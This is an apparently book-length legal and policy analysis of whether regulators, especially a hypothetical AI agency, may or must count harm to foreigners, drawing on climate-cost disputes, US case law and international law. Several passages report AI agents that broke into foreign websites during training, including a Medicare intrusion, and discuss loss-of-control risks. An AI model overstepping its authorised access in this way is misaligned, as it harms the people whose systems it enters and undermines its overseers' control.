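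Gayer and Viscusi would accept giving foreigners partial weight if researchers could show that other countries reciprocate or that Americans care what happens to foreigners. They object that the government chose full weight without evidence of either. They add that an agency counting benefits abroad must also count costs abroad. For AI regulation, those costs would include foreign patients waiting longer for a medical model.

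The EPA's 2014 proposal to limit carbon dioxide from power plants shows how much counting foreign benefits can matter. The agency estimated that in 2030 the plan would cost $7.3 billion and bring $30 billion of climate benefits worldwide. Gayer and Viscusi put the American share at $2.1 billion to $6.9 billion, less than the cost. On these figures, the climate benefits alone would have covered the cost once a dollar of foreign benefit counted for between 2 and 19 cents of American benefit. The EPA also claimed large domestic health benefits from cleaner air, so the plan didn't depend on counting foreigners.

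### Where the harm falls, and whose preferences count

Rowell separates *scope*, which is where the harm happens, from *economic standing*, which is whose preferences the analyst adds up. Critics of the climate figures had treated them as one. An agency can count harm in Bangladesh using only Americans' preferences, by asking what Americans would pay to prevent it. They might pay because they have relatives there, trade with the country, or don't want people to drown.

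She multiplies harm abroad by an "internalization factor", which plays the same role as *w* but reflects what Americans would pay to prevent that harm. When she wrote, the official estimate of worldwide damage was $37 for each ton of carbon dioxide, of which $3 to $9 fell on the United States. A factor of 0 gives the domestic figure and a factor of 1 gives the full $37. If the domestic damage was $6 and Americans would pay half as much as foreigners would to prevent the harm abroad, the factor would be 0.5 and the right figure would be about $21.50.

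This partly answers the complaint about unelected officials, because they would base the weight on foreign harm on their own citizens' preferences and would not need to impose a moral theory. Cheap precautions would also be easy to justify. The $5 million safeguard in the hospital case would pass if Americans were willing to pay about 1.5 cents each for it.

The difficulty is finding out what people would pay. Rowell found that studies of what Americans would pay to prevent climate damage worldwide were extremely rare. Nobody appears to have established the equivalent figure for AI either. Without one, an official could choose almost any factor and attribute it to the public.

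On the law, Rowell is closer to Gayer and Viscusi than to their opponents. In 2010 the government group that produced the climate figures asserted in one sentence that agencies could generally use either global or domestic values. Rowell replies that each agency has to check its own statute, and that none seemed to have done so. The government also valued foreign deaths inconsistently. A Canadian killed by American ozone pollution counted for $0 in an EPA analysis, while one killed by American carbon dioxide counted for about $4.7 million.

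One part of the Clean Air Act does deal with foreigners. A House report of 1965 said that the United States "cannot in good conscience decline to protect its neighbors" from pollution beyond their legal control. Section 115 gives effect to that concern through a short procedure:

1. The EPA finds that American pollution endangers people in another country.
2. It notifies the governor of the state where the pollution starts.
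3. The state revises its pollution plan, and the foreign country may appear at the hearings.

The procedure applies only if the other country gives the United States essentially the same rights. When Rowell wrote, the EPA had never used it.

Dan Farber, a law professor at Berkeley, reads section 115 as support for counting foreigners more widely. In Legal Planet's *Whose Benefits Count?*, he combines it with the National Environmental Policy Act, which tells agencies to support international cooperation on the environment where this is consistent with foreign policy. He argues that giving weight to foreign damage is a reasonable way to seek that cooperation. Rowell finds it hard to resist the opposite inference, that if Congress wrote a special procedure for foreign harm, it may have meant agencies to address such harm only through that procedure.

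Farber's reading fits the purpose of the section, but Rowell's concern matters for anyone drafting an AI law. If a legislature required developers to warn foreign victims of a break-in and said nothing else about people abroad, a court might conclude that the rest of the law protected only residents. The drafters could prevent this by stating that the warning duty does not limit whose safety the regulator may consider.

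### Fifteen years of the social cost of carbon

The social cost of carbon has been the fullest test of these arguments in American regulation. Since 2003 agencies had followed Circular A-4, in which the White House told them to focus their regulatory analysis on benefits and costs to citizens and residents, and to report effects beyond the border separately.

In 2010 an interagency group under President Barack Obama chose a figure that counted damage worldwide, with a central value of $21 a ton. It reasoned that emissions do damage everywhere and that the United States could not solve the problem alone. It also suggested that 7% to 23% of the damage would fall on Americans, taking the low end from a climate model and the high end from the American share of the world economy. A 2013 update raised the central value to $32 and kept the 7% to 23% range.

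President Donald Trump disbanded the group in March 2017 and told agencies to follow the 2003 circular. The EPA produced interim figures for damage within the United States. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, compared the methods in 2020. At a 3% discount rate, the damage from a ton emitted that year was $50 under the old method and $7 under the new one, which implies a domestic share of about 14%. Agencies also used a 7% rate, which lowered the new method's figure to about $1.

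President Joe Biden re-established the group on his first day in office. In February 2021 it returned to a worldwide figure of $51 a ton and warned that the existing domestic estimates missed much of the harm that reaches Americans from abroad. In late 2023 the EPA published its own estimate of $190, which was higher mainly because it used newer evidence on damage and a lower discount rate.

| Year | Whose losses counted | Central figure per ton | American share |
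|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Everyone's | $21 (2007 dollars) | 7–23% |
| 2013 | Everyone's | $32 (2007 dollars) | 7–23% |
| 2017 | Americans' | $7 (2018 dollars) | About 14% |
| 2021 | Everyone's | $51 (2020 dollars) | No official share |
| 2023 (EPA) | Everyone's | $190 (2020 dollars) | Not used for the main figure |
| 2025 | Nobody's, in most decisions | Withdrawn | None |

The White House also rewrote Circular A-4 in November 2023. The new version kept American citizens and residents as the normal focus, but said it could be particularly appropriate to include foreigners in the main analysis in four situations:

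- when harm abroad was a useful stand-in for harm to Americans that was hard to measure
- when it was a useful stand-in for effects on national interests, such as security
- when counting it might encourage other countries to regulate the same problem
- when domestic or international law required or supported counting it

Many AI risks would meet these conditions. An attack on hospitals abroad, for instance, might reveal a weakness that criminals could use against American hospitals. The revised circular was a compromise between a rule of equal weight and Gayer and Viscusi's position, because it required an agency to give a reason before counting effects on foreigners.

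It applied to most final rules only from 1 January 2025, and on 31 January Trump ordered the White House budget office to revoke it and bring back the 2003 version. He had already disbanded the climate group for a second time on his first day in office. In May the budget office told agencies to leave the monetary cost of greenhouse gas emissions out of their decisions unless a statute plainly required it.

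Sunstein, who oversaw regulatory review when the first figure appeared, wrote in 2014 that the figure was binding until the government changed it through an appropriate process. Three presidential orders have changed the policy since then, and Congress voted on none of them. If an AI regulator counted foreign harm because of White House guidance, its policy could change in the same way. Companies might redesign their safeguards to meet a standard that the next president abandoned.

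### How the courts ruled

In *Zero Zone v. Department of Energy* (2016), manufacturers challenged new efficiency standards for commercial refrigerators. They argued that the department, acting under a statute about national energy conservation, had compared benefits to the world with costs to the United States. The federal appeals court in Chicago rejected the argument. The department had explained that saving energy at home has effects worldwide, and the manufacturers hadn't identified any foreign costs that it had left out.

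The statute helped because it let the department consider "other factors the Secretary considers relevant". A year earlier, Rowell had criticised the department's proposed standards for walk-in coolers and freezers for using the worldwide figure without claiming that this clause or any other authorised it. In *Zero Zone* the department had at least answered the objection.

*California v. Bernhardt* (2020) concerned methane that oil and gas companies release on federal land. The Interior Department limited these releases in 2016, then repealed most of the limits in 2018 after counting only the damage to Americans. A federal court in California struck down the repeal, partly because of that calculation. The court pointed out that it ignored harm to Americans living abroad, to American companies' foreign property and suppliers, and to the country's security. Most of this reasoning concerns American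 interests, so the ruling gives little support to counting foreigners for their own sake.

Three months later, a federal court in Wyoming struck down most of the original 2016 rule, partly because Interior had not considered domestic costs and benefits separately. The department had now lost one case for leaving out foreign damage and another partly for combining it with domestic damage. Agencies can reduce the risk of losing on either ground by publishing both a domestic total and a worldwide total and explaining which one supports the decision.

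A federal judge in Louisiana blocked Biden's worldwide figures in February 2022. An appeals court suspended that order a month later, then ended the case in October because the states that had sued could not show that the figures themselves had harmed them. So the lawsuit did not settle whether the worldwide figures were legal.

The law has changed since these cases. When Rowell wrote, judges usually accepted an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute if it was reasonable, a rule known as *Chevron* deference. The Supreme Court ended that rule in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), and judges now decide for themselves which reading is best. Benesch's *D.C. Circuit Rejects DOE’s Use Of Emergency Authority* (2026) describes a recent example. The court threw out an Energy Department order that used an emergency power to keep a Michigan coal plant open, because the court read "emergency" as an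 immediate threat to the electricity supply.

An AI agency can therefore no longer rely on the argument that a vague statute allows either approach. It would be safer with a clause like the one in *Zero Zone*, since Congress can still deliberately give an agency discretion under *Loper Bright*.

### The repeal of the endangerment finding

In 2007 the Supreme Court held in *Massachusetts v. EPA* that greenhouse gases are "air pollutants" under the Clean Air Act. Two years later the EPA found that these gases endanger public health and welfare. According to Gallagher & Kennedy's *EPA Rescission of 2009 “Endangerment Finding” for Greenhouse Gas Emissions*, the agency considered the "global" effects of emissions when it made that finding, which became the basis for limits on emissions from new vehicles.

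On 12 February 2026 the EPA repealed both the finding and the vehicle limits. Beveridge & Diamond's *EPA Strikes at the Roots of Federal GHG Regulations* (2026) sets out its reasons:

- "Air pollution" in the vehicle section of the Act means pollution that endangers people through local or regional exposure, which excludes worldwide climate change.
- The Act requires a clear chain of causes from the vehicles to the harm, and the chain from American cars to climate damage is too weak.
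- Ending all these emissions would have a trivial effect on the climate, so the limits were futile.
- A decision this important needs clear authorisation from Congress, under what the Supreme Court calls the major questions doctrine.

The agency had also proposed a scientific argument against the finding but dropped it, so the repeal depends on its reading of the law.

The first reason concerns how harm travels, not the nationality of the victims. Exhaust that drifted from Detroit into Canada could still count as regional pollution, while an Arizona heatwave made worse by American emissions would not count, even if every victim were American. The repeal shows that an agency can exclude almost all foreign harm by redefining the danger, without mentioning foreigners or deciding to ignore them.

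A future AI agency could do something similar. Suppose its statute required it to protect the public from "dangerous AI systems". A new director might interpret "dangerous" to mean dangerous only to a system's users. The agency would then have no authority over an agent that broke into Australian websites, or over a chatbot that helped someone in Ohio design a pathogen. A definition of harm that covers people who never use the system would prevent this and protect Americans as well as foreigners.

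A country with one small AI developer could also make the futility argument, saying that its rules would hardly affect total global risk. This would be reasonable for a risk that depends on the combined actions of many developers, but not for a break-in by one company's agent, because stopping that agent prevents the whole harm.

### The litigation over the repeal

Mondaq's *Challenges To EPA's Repeal Of The 2009 Endangerment Finding* (2026) describes the two main cases, both in the federal appeals court in Washington. Seventeen health and environmental organisations sued on 18 February, the day the rule was published. A coalition including 24 states and 10 cities followed on 19 March. In April, 16 groups also asked the EPA to reconsider the rule, and parties to the lawsuits asked the court to delay the main written arguments until June while the agency decided whether to do so.

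Young people brought a separate challenge and asked the court to suspend the repeal while the case was pending. A panel of judges refused on 5 October (Lotshaw, 2026, *Youths Lose Bid To Stay Nix Of GHG Endangerment Finding*). The refusal left the repeal in force, as it had been since April, but did not decide whether the repeal was lawful.

The Supreme Court may decide the question. Nilsen (2026), in *19 years ago, the Supreme Court told EPA it could regulate climate*, notes that none of the five justices in the 2007 majority is still on the court, while three of the four dissenters are. Jody Freeman, who directs Harvard Law School's environmental law programme, told her that the administration is counting on five votes for arguments that lost in 2007. Freeman and other experts said that if it gets those votes, only Congress could restore the EPA's authority.

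That outcome would last longer than any change to the social cost of carbon. A president can replace a predecessor's guidance within days, but if the Supreme Court decides that a statute covers only local or regional harm, no later president can tell the agency to read it more widely. An AI regulator that stretched a vague statute to protect foreigners might prompt a ruling that stops its successors from protecting them.

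### A reactor in the Philippines and refunds for fraud victims

In 1980 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed the American company Westinghouse to export a reactor to a site near a volcano in the Philippines. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, wanted the commission to assess the danger to people living there. The commission declined and limited its review to effects on the United States and on areas outside any country's territory, such as the oceans.

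The federal appeals court in Washington upheld that decision in *NRDC v. NRC* (1981). Judge Malcolm Wilkey found no duty to prepare an environmental study of effects that would occur only inside another country. He also worried that an American safety review would interfere with a foreign government's choice. The Philippines built the plant but never operated it.

The case closely resembles an exported AI risk, since an American company was sending a dangerous technology to people whom the statute didn't mention. It shows how easily an agency can give such people no weight. But the Philippine government had asked for the reactor and could regulate it, whereas Australia had not asked for OpenAI's agent and could not inspect it. Concern for foreign sovereignty would therefore have supported American supervision of the agent.

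Congress took the opposite approach with fraud. The US SAFE WEB Act of 2006 expanded the consumer protection powers of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The FTC may act on unfair or deceptive practices in foreign commerce if they are likely to cause foreseeable injury in the United States or involve material conduct there. Its remedies expressly include "restitution to domestic or foreign victims". The FTC could therefore act against an American company that cheated only people in Kenya, as long as an important part of the fraud took place in the United States.

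This wording leaves almost no doubt that the FTC may help foreigners. But it doesn't require the agency to take their cases, and it gives foreign victims only the remedies that exist for Americans. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court held that the commission could not use one of its most important powers to seek refunds. Although the case didn't concern foreigners, the ruling made it harder for victims everywhere to get compensation.

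The SAFE WEB Act is also temporary. Congress renewed it in 2012 and in 2020, when it extended the Act until 30 September 2027. Opponents can therefore end the power by blocking renewal, without winning a vote to repeal it.

### What this means for an AI agency

Suppose Congress created an AI agency to "protect the public from serious risks" and said nothing about foreigners. The agency could probably publish estimates of deaths abroad. It could also rely on them in modest decisions if it tied them to the statute's purpose and explained its reasons, as the Energy Department did with refrigerators. Blocking a major model mainly to protect foreigners would be much riskier legally, since the developer would argue that Congress had never clearly authorised such an important decision.

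The agency could avoid many of these disputes by calculating each result twice, once with a foreign weight of 0 and once with a weight of 1. If a precaution passed both times, the agency could defend it on domestic grounds alone. A new government could change the agency's approach to the remaining cases through guidance, but to repeal a finished rule, it would need reasons that could survive in court.

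A statute that told the agency to protect "the people of the United States" would be more stable but narrower. Officials could still count an attack on foreign hospitals to the extent that it threatened Americans by spreading disease, disrupting trade or giving other attackers a method to copy. They might also count what Americans would pay to prevent it, since Rowell thinks a domestic reading of the Clean Air Act could allow regulators to count such preferences. But they could not treat the patients' lives alone as a sufficient reason to act. A later government that wanted to go further would have to persuade Congress to amend the law.

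If the statute instead required the agency to consider harm to people "in any country", ignoring foreign deaths would be a legal error. A new director couldn't remove that duty with a memo, but could still give foreign losses a very low weight or put few staff on the problem. In a parliamentary country such as Australia, a government with a majority in both houses could repeal the duty more easily than an American president could.

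Britain's climate policy suggests a way to spare officials from deciding how much weight to give foreign harm. From 2009 the government based its carbon values on the cost of meeting emissions targets already set by Parliament and international agreements, instead of on estimates of climate damage. Officials therefore no longer had to decide whose damage counted. According to Gayer and Viscusi, the central value was £4.48 a ton for 2014, rising to £77.66 for 2030 as the targets became stricter.

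A legislature could similarly set a maximum acceptable probability of a catastrophe and tell the AI regulator to find the cheapest way of staying below it. The target would still reflect a judgement about foreigners, but elected politicians would have made it. The method would work less well for AI than for emissions, because a government can measure its emissions but nobody can measure the probability of an AI catastrophe with similar confidence. Officials who wanted weaker rules could lower their estimate of the risk without changing the target.

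Even when a duty is clear, someone must be able to enforce it. The Canadian mining company in the asbestos case could not challenge a ban that threatened its business. If an AI agency ignored a statutory duty to consider hospital patients in southern Africa, the patients might be unable to sue, and the case would then depend on finding an American harmed by the same decision.

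## Does international or constitutional law already require it?

A country has duties to other states under international law even when its own statutes don't mention foreigners. The main one here is the no-harm rule, which requires a state to take care that activities on its territory, including those of private companies, do not cause significant harm to other states. The rule binds every country that hosts AI developers. But judges developed it in disputes over fumes, mines and rivers, governments disagree about whether it covers harm done through computers, and few AI regulators would have to apply it.

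### How the no-harm rule developed

The no-harm rule is part of customary international law. A practice becomes customary law when states generally follow it because they think the law requires it. It then binds even states that never signed a treaty on the subject.

In the 1920s and 1930s, a privately owned smelter at Trail, British Columbia, released sulphur dioxide that drifted over the border and damaged farms and forests in Washington State. The United States and Canada sent the dispute to a tribunal, which ruled in 1941 that no country may use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that causes injury by fumes in another country, when the injury is serious and proven by clear and convincing evidence. The tribunal also ordered controls on the smelter's emissions. Canada had already accepted responsibility for past damage, which makes *Trail Smelter* a weaker precedent than its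 fame suggests, but the tribunal did hold a government responsible for a company's pollution.

In *Corfu Channel* (1949), the International Court of Justice ruled that Albania should have warned two British warships that struck mines in its waters, killing more than 40 sailors. The court did not find that Albania had laid the mines, but concluded that it must have known about them because it watched the strait closely. The court said a state may not knowingly let anyone use its territory for acts contrary to the rights of other states. This version of the rule isn't limited to pollution, so it could cover a computer break-in, but it depends on what the government knew.

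In *Pulp Mills* (2010), Argentina objected to mills that Uruguay had authorised on the river between them. The court held that a government in Uruguay's position must pass suitable rules, enforce them vigilantly, monitor private operators, and assess the environmental effects of a project that might do significant damage across the border. It also found that Uruguay had broken its treaty duty to inform Argentina in time. But Argentina couldn't prove unlawful pollution, so the one mill that had been built stayed open and Argentina received no compensation.

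Five years later, the court found that Costa Rica had broken the duty to assess when it built a road beside the San Juan River. Nicaragua had not proved that the road caused it significant harm, but Costa Rica should still have studied the risk.

In its advisory opinion on climate change of 23 July 2025, the court applied the duty to a danger that no single country causes. It said that a state may break the law by failing to regulate private companies' emissions, or by licensing and subsidising fossil fuels. It also said that a state can't escape responsibility merely because others emit too, and that the standard of care is stringent because the threat is so grave. This reasoning would help a country that wanted to hold a source state responsible for AI risks. But the court was describing a duty to protect the climate and other parts of the environment, and its advisory opinions are not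 binding.

### What due diligence would require

The no-harm rule requires due diligence, which means taking reasonable preventive measures, but it doesn't make a state liable for every accident. A state that fails to take these measures may be in breach even if nothing goes wrong. The rule requires more care when the possible harm is worse, and courts expect more from countries with more money and expertise.

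If the United States had applied this standard in the spring of 2026 to OpenAI's plan to train agents on the live internet, it would have needed rules that covered internal training as well as public releases. It would have assessed the danger before training began, checked that OpenAI was monitoring its agents, and notified other countries if a serious danger to them remained. No federal AI law required this, and California's law covered only catastrophic risks.

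Due diligence seems to rule out a foreign weight of 0 where the harm could be significant, because a regulator that deliberately ignored all harm abroad could hardly claim to have taken reasonable care. The duty doesn't specify how much a government must spend on protecting foreigners, and no court has used it to set a specific number. A rich country would struggle to defend refusing the $5 million hospital safeguard, but it could more plausibly argue that reasonable care doesn't require the $50 billion pandemic precaution.

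### Do the 2001 articles cover AI?

The most detailed account of the duty is *Draft Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001) by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts that drafts and clarifies international law. In the preamble, the commission writes that states' freedom to permit activities on their territory "is not unlimited". In its commentary on a previous draft, *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities* (1998), the commission said the duty applies when a state authorises and regulates an activity, before any harm has occurred.

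The 2001 articles set out a procedure that an AI regulator could follow almost step by step:

1. The source state requires companies to get authorisation before they begin a hazardous activity.
2. It bases its decision on an assessment of the possible harm abroad.
3. If the assessment shows a risk of significant harm, the source state informs the states likely to suffer it and waits up to six months for their replies.
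4. The states consult and look for a solution based on "an equitable balance of interests".
5. If they can't agree, the source state may go ahead, but it must still take the other states' interests into account.

The source state therefore makes the final decision but has to weigh the risk to foreigners. Under the articles, it must consider the size of the risk, the benefits of the activity, the cost of prevention, and how much of that cost each state is willing to pay. A regulator following these rules could approve a useful medical AI model even if it posed some danger abroad.

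The procedure would be awkward to apply to AI. The commission had in mind projects such as dams and chemical plants, which usually threaten a few neighbouring countries, whereas a frontier model could affect almost every country. Six months is also a long time in the life of a model, and few developers currently need authorisation.

The definition of risk suits AI better. It includes "a low probability of causing disastrous" harm, so a government can't dismiss an engineered pandemic just because it is unlikely. But the articles cover only harm that an activity causes through its "physical consequences". The commission added these words to exclude matters such as monetary policy, which can damage other countries' economies without any physical effect.

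The official commentary goes further and requires the harm to result from the activity's own physical qualities. In its example, the articles cover the danger that a weapons stockpile will explode, but not the danger that somebody will later use the weapons in a war.

On this reading, the articles probably do not cover a cyberattack. If criminals used a model to shut down hospitals, the deaths would be physical harm, but the criminals' decision to attack would resemble the decision to use the stored weapons. The Medicare intrusion involved no criminal, but it also falls outside the articles because the agent took and wrote files, and nobody has reported any physical damage.

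An engineered pathogen raises the same difficulty as the hospital attack. The articles would clearly cover a laboratory that let a virus escape, but much less clearly a company whose chatbot helped somebody design one, since that person would still have to make and release it. A lawyer for the affected state could reply that misuse is what makes the chatbot hazardous, but the stockpile example weakens that argument.

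Loss of control is the closest case to an explosion in the stockpile, because the system itself causes the harm without anyone misusing it. If the system has crashed a power grid or killed people, the harm seems physical enough to count, though a strict reader might object that the system acts by sending data, which isn't physical in the ordinary sense. The commission was trying to keep economic policy, such as setting interest rates, out of the articles, and that has little in common with a system that kills people.

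These questions of wording matter less because the articles are not binding in themselves. Pemmaraju (2023), in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*, records that the UN General Assembly "took note" of them. In 2015 the United Nations' *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities* listed no treaty based on them. The articles therefore bind states only where they describe customary law. The court's judgments strongly support the duties to take care and to assess serious risks, but give less support to the requirement of prior authorisation.

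### The dispute over cyberspace

For the Medicare intrusion, Australia would do better to rely on *Corfu Channel*, which doesn't require physical damage. But it would then face a long-running disagreement about whether due diligence is a legal duty in cyberspace.

In 2015 a UN group of government experts agreed on a voluntary norm that states should not knowingly let others use their territory for internationally wrongful acts involving computers. France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan have since said that states have a binding duty of due diligence in cyberspace. The United States said in 2021 that it had not found enough state practice, or enough belief among states that the law requires it, to support a general duty. Britain argued that there was no specific rule for cyberspace yet, partly because states had called the norm non-binding. Israel and New Zealand have also expressed doubts.

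Australia's position would not make the case easy. Australia has said that a state should take reasonable steps if it knows about an internationally wrongful act coming from its territory and is able to stop the act. Usually only states commit such acts, and OpenAI is a private company. The *Corfu Channel* principle is broader, because a private break-in can violate another state's rights without being an internationally wrongful act.

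Australia would also have to show that the American government knew about the danger. Nothing published so far suggests that it knew about the agent in June, when OpenAI itself had not noticed the intrusion. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), an influential study of international law in cyberspace, reports that most of its experts thought a state must act against harmful operations it knows about but has no duty to monitor for them or prevent them in advance. Under that rule, a government could avoid responsibility by not asking what its developers were doing.

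The American government has a weaker claim to ignorance now that OpenAI has disclosed its agents' break-ins. It may not know which website an agent will enter next, but it knows that training runs of this kind can lead to break-ins. A court could treat that as enough knowledge to require precautions.

Scholars have tried to settle the law while governments disagree. The Oxford Process is a group of international lawyers that includes Harold Koh, a former legal adviser to the US State Department. According to Harvard Law School's *Protecting human rights in the age of AI*, more than 100 leaders in the field have signed each of the group's statements on cyberspace, and the group plans to address AI too. According to Just Security, the group's statement on elections includes a duty of due diligence as well as a duty not to attack other countries' elections.

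Koh and Walton (2026) argue in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call* that technology leaders' warnings about AI make international legal efforts to regulate it urgent. Those warnings might also matter as evidence, because governments can't easily claim that a danger was unforeseeable when the heads of their AI companies have warned of it in public. Scholars could issue a statement on what due diligence means for AI training, and courts do consult such work. But customary law comes from what states do and accept, so the objections of the country that hosts most of the leading developers would still matter a great deal.

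### Does precaution require states to prevent extinction?

The fullest argument that international law already obliges states to regulate AI comes from Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*. It concerns the risk of human extinction and runs roughly as follows:

1. Many experts think AI could cause human extinction, although scientists disagree about whether the threat is real and how likely it is.
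2. According to the precautionary principle, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage.
3. The principle applies outside environmental law and can oblige states to act.
4. The right to life requires states to protect people from foreseeable threats, including threats from private companies.
5. States must therefore regulate AI to reduce the risk of extinction.

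For the first step, they cite a 2022 survey in which more than a third of AI researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. They combine precaution with human rights partly because it may be hard to find an international court with jurisdiction over a claim based on precaution alone, whereas several bodies already hear human rights complaints.

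They also say that existing regulation does not address the existential threat. That claim is out of date, because the three American state laws and the EU's code of practice now cover loss of control. These measures may be too weak, but a source state could cite them as evidence of due diligence.

The third step is harder to defend. Druzin and colleagues support it with treaties on chemicals and biotechnology, and with European Union courts that apply precaution to public health and consumer safety. In 2011 the seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea said that states sponsoring private seabed contractors must respond to "plausible indications of potential risks", even when the science is incomplete. The chamber also saw a trend towards treating precaution as customary law. This is a good comparison for AI because the state was supervising private companies whose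 work might do damage that nobody could confidently predict.

But their footnotes contain strong evidence against them. In 1998 the appeal body of the World Trade Organization (WTO) said that precaution had yet to receive "authoritative formulation", at least outside environmental law. In 2006 a WTO panel found that no international court had authoritatively recognised it as a general rule. In 2007 the legal scholar Arie Trouwborst concluded that in general international law it applied only to the environment. Courts have given precaution more weight since then, but mainly in cases about the sea and the climate.

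Many examples from outside environmental law also concern a government protecting its own people. In a dispute over asbestos, the WTO's Appellate Body allowed governments to base health rules on a respected minority opinion among scientists. That ruling would help Australia defend restrictions on an American AI model, but it doesn't show that the United States must restrain the model to protect Australians.

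Druzin and colleagues acknowledge a weaker interpretation, under which precaution justifies regulation but doesn't require it. They also consider a much stronger one, under which developers would have to prove that a product was safe before selling it. They think this is logical for AI because developers are best placed to understand their own systems, but they accept that it has too little international support. In *Pulp Mills*, the court held that a precautionary approach did not reverse the burden of proof.

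Critics of AI regulation argue that it would sacrifice assured benefits to prevent speculative harm. Druzin and colleagues reply that international law calls for cost-effective measures, which is different from requiring a regulation's benefits to exceed its costs. They also cite Sunstein, who supports a large margin of safety against catastrophes whose probability nobody can calculate. Their argument answers the claim that uncertainty justifies waiting, but it doesn't establish how much safety the law requires, since a government could choose the cheapest way to reduce risk slightly and still call its policy cost-effective.

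The fourth step depends on how uncertain a threat to life can be. In *Osman v. United Kingdom* (1998), a case about the police, the European Court of Human Rights asked whether the authorities knew, or should have known, of a "real and immediate risk" to a particular person. Extinction from AI would rarely meet that test. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights, has since taken a broader view, saying in its General Comment 36 that states must respond to "reasonably foreseeable threats", even if nobody dies in the end.

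The committee's decisions are more cautious than its general statements. In *Daniel Billy v. Australia*, it considered the danger that rising seas might pose in 10 to 15 years. It found violations of other rights, but it found no violation of the right to life, partly because Australia and others still had time to act. The European Court relied on precaution in *Tătar v. Romania* (2009) after the gold mine in the case had already spilled cyanide, but no comparable event has shown that AI could kill everyone.

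The argument therefore supports a duty to investigate serious warnings and take proportionate measures. It gives less support to a duty to stop AI development or spend whatever it takes to reduce the risk of extinction.

### Do human rights duties reach people abroad?

Human rights treaties usually oblige a state to protect people within its jurisdiction, which normally means its territory. This limit matters less for extinction risk than for other AI risks, because residents of the state where the risk originates would also be in danger and could bring a claim themselves. If they won stricter regulation, it would protect foreigners too.

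In April 2024, in a case brought by a group of older Swiss women, the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Switzerland had failed to protect its residents adequately from climate change. If Switzerland cuts its emissions in response, people in Bangladesh will benefit slightly, even though the court did not consider their rights. But the patients in southern Africa couldn't rely on American residents to bring a claim about an attack that threatened only foreign hospitals, so they would need rights of their own against the United States.

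The Inter-American Court of Human Rights gave the answer most favorable to foreigners in a 2017 advisory opinion. It said a state may be responsible for significant damage to people abroad from activities on its territory or under its control, even if it doesn't control the victims or the place where they live. Druzin and colleagues conclude that this principle clearly applies to the threat from AI. The UN Human Rights Committee takes a similar position on companies whose activities have a direct and foreseeable effect on life abroad.

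The European Court of Human Rights has rejected this approach. In *Duarte Agostinho* (2024), six young Portuguese people brought a climate case against Portugal and more than 30 other European countries. The court dismissed the claim against Portugal because the applicants had not first used the Portuguese courts. As for the other countries, it held that their control over emissions did not bring people in Portugal within their jurisdiction. It feared that ruling otherwise would give states duties to people almost anywhere in the world. The same concern would apply to AI, since one company's model can affect people in every country.

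Germany's Constitutional Court has gone further than the European Court. In 2020 it held that the German foreign intelligence service must respect the privacy and press freedom of foreigners abroad, because the constitution binds German officials wherever they act. The case concerned officials' own surveillance, so it doesn't establish that a regulator must protect foreigners from a private company.

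A 2021 climate ruling came closer to that question. People in Bangladesh and Nepal argued that Germany was doing too little about its emissions. The court left open whether Germany had a constitutional duty to protect them, and held that even if it did, Germany had not broken that duty.

In July 2025, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court decided a case about Ramstein, an American air base in Germany that helped relay signals for drone strikes in Yemen. Two Yemeni men whose relatives had died in a strike wanted Germany to do more to make the United States comply with international law. The court accepted that Germany can have a duty to protect foreigners abroad if there is a sufficient connection to German state authority and a serious danger of systematic violations of the international law that protects life. The men lost because the court did not find such a danger.

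The table applies these tests to the hospital attack, assuming in each case that the treaty or constitution binds the source state.

| Decision | What the state must control or do | Would it protect the hospital patients? |
|---|---|---|
| Inter-American Court (2017) | It controls the activity that causes the harm | Probably, if the court extended the rule beyond the environment |
| UN Human Rights Committee (General Comment 36) | It hosts a company whose work directly and foreseeably affects life abroad | Perhaps, but criminals' involvement makes the effect less direct |
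| European Court (*Duarte Agostinho*) | It controls the territory or the people; control over the activity is not enough | No |
| German court (2020) | Its own officials infringe the person's rights | No, because private criminals carry out the attack |
| German court (2025) | It has a sufficient connection to the danger, and systematic violations of international law are likely | Uncertain, since an isolated criminal attack might not qualify |

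The United States, which matters most, has accepted the fewest of these duties. It never ratified the American Convention on Human Rights. It ratified the UN treaty on civil and political rights but has long maintained that the treaty creates no obligations to people outside its territory. China has signed that treaty but not ratified it.

The American constitution offers little more. In *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989), the Supreme Court held that the constitution generally gives people no right to government protection from private violence. In 2020 the court repeated that foreigners outside American territory generally have no constitutional rights. Patients abroad would therefore have to overcome both rulings, the first of which also applies to Americans.

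### A duty on the state is not yet a duty on its agency

International law treats an agency's actions as those of the state, and a government can't use its own statutes to excuse a breach. An AI regulator could therefore follow its mandate exactly and still put its country in breach of the no-harm rule. But the regulator's staff have to obey the mandate, and domestic law determines whether they can also apply the international duty.

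Germany's constitution makes the general rules of international law part of federal law and places them above ordinary statutes. If German judges accepted that the no-harm rule covered AI, a German regulator would have to respect the rule even if its statute mentioned only Germans. In Britain and Australia, a clear statute overrides customary international law, and a treaty usually binds officials only after the legislature has put it into domestic law.

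Congress can also override customary international law within the United States. The Senate declared that the main provisions of the civil and political rights treaty were not enforceable in American courts without further legislation. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that even a judgment of the International Court of Justice was not automatically enforceable in those courts.

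International law can still influence how American judges read a vague statute. Since 1804 the Supreme Court has said that they should avoid interpretations that violate international law if another is possible. An agency told to "protect the public" could cite the no-harm rule to support counting deaths abroad. This argument would be stronger for a duty the United States accepts, such as preventing serious cross-border pollution, than for one it disputes, such as due diligence in cyberspace.

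An affected state would also struggle to enforce the duty. The International Court of Justice can decide a dispute only if both states consent. The United States withdrew its general consent in the 1980s after Nicaragua sued it, and China has not given any. To sue the United States, Australia would need either a treaty that sent this kind of dispute to the court or America's agreement to appear. Winning might not bring a quick remedy either. Albania refused to pay the compensation ordered in *Corfu Channel* and did not settle with Britain until the 1990s.

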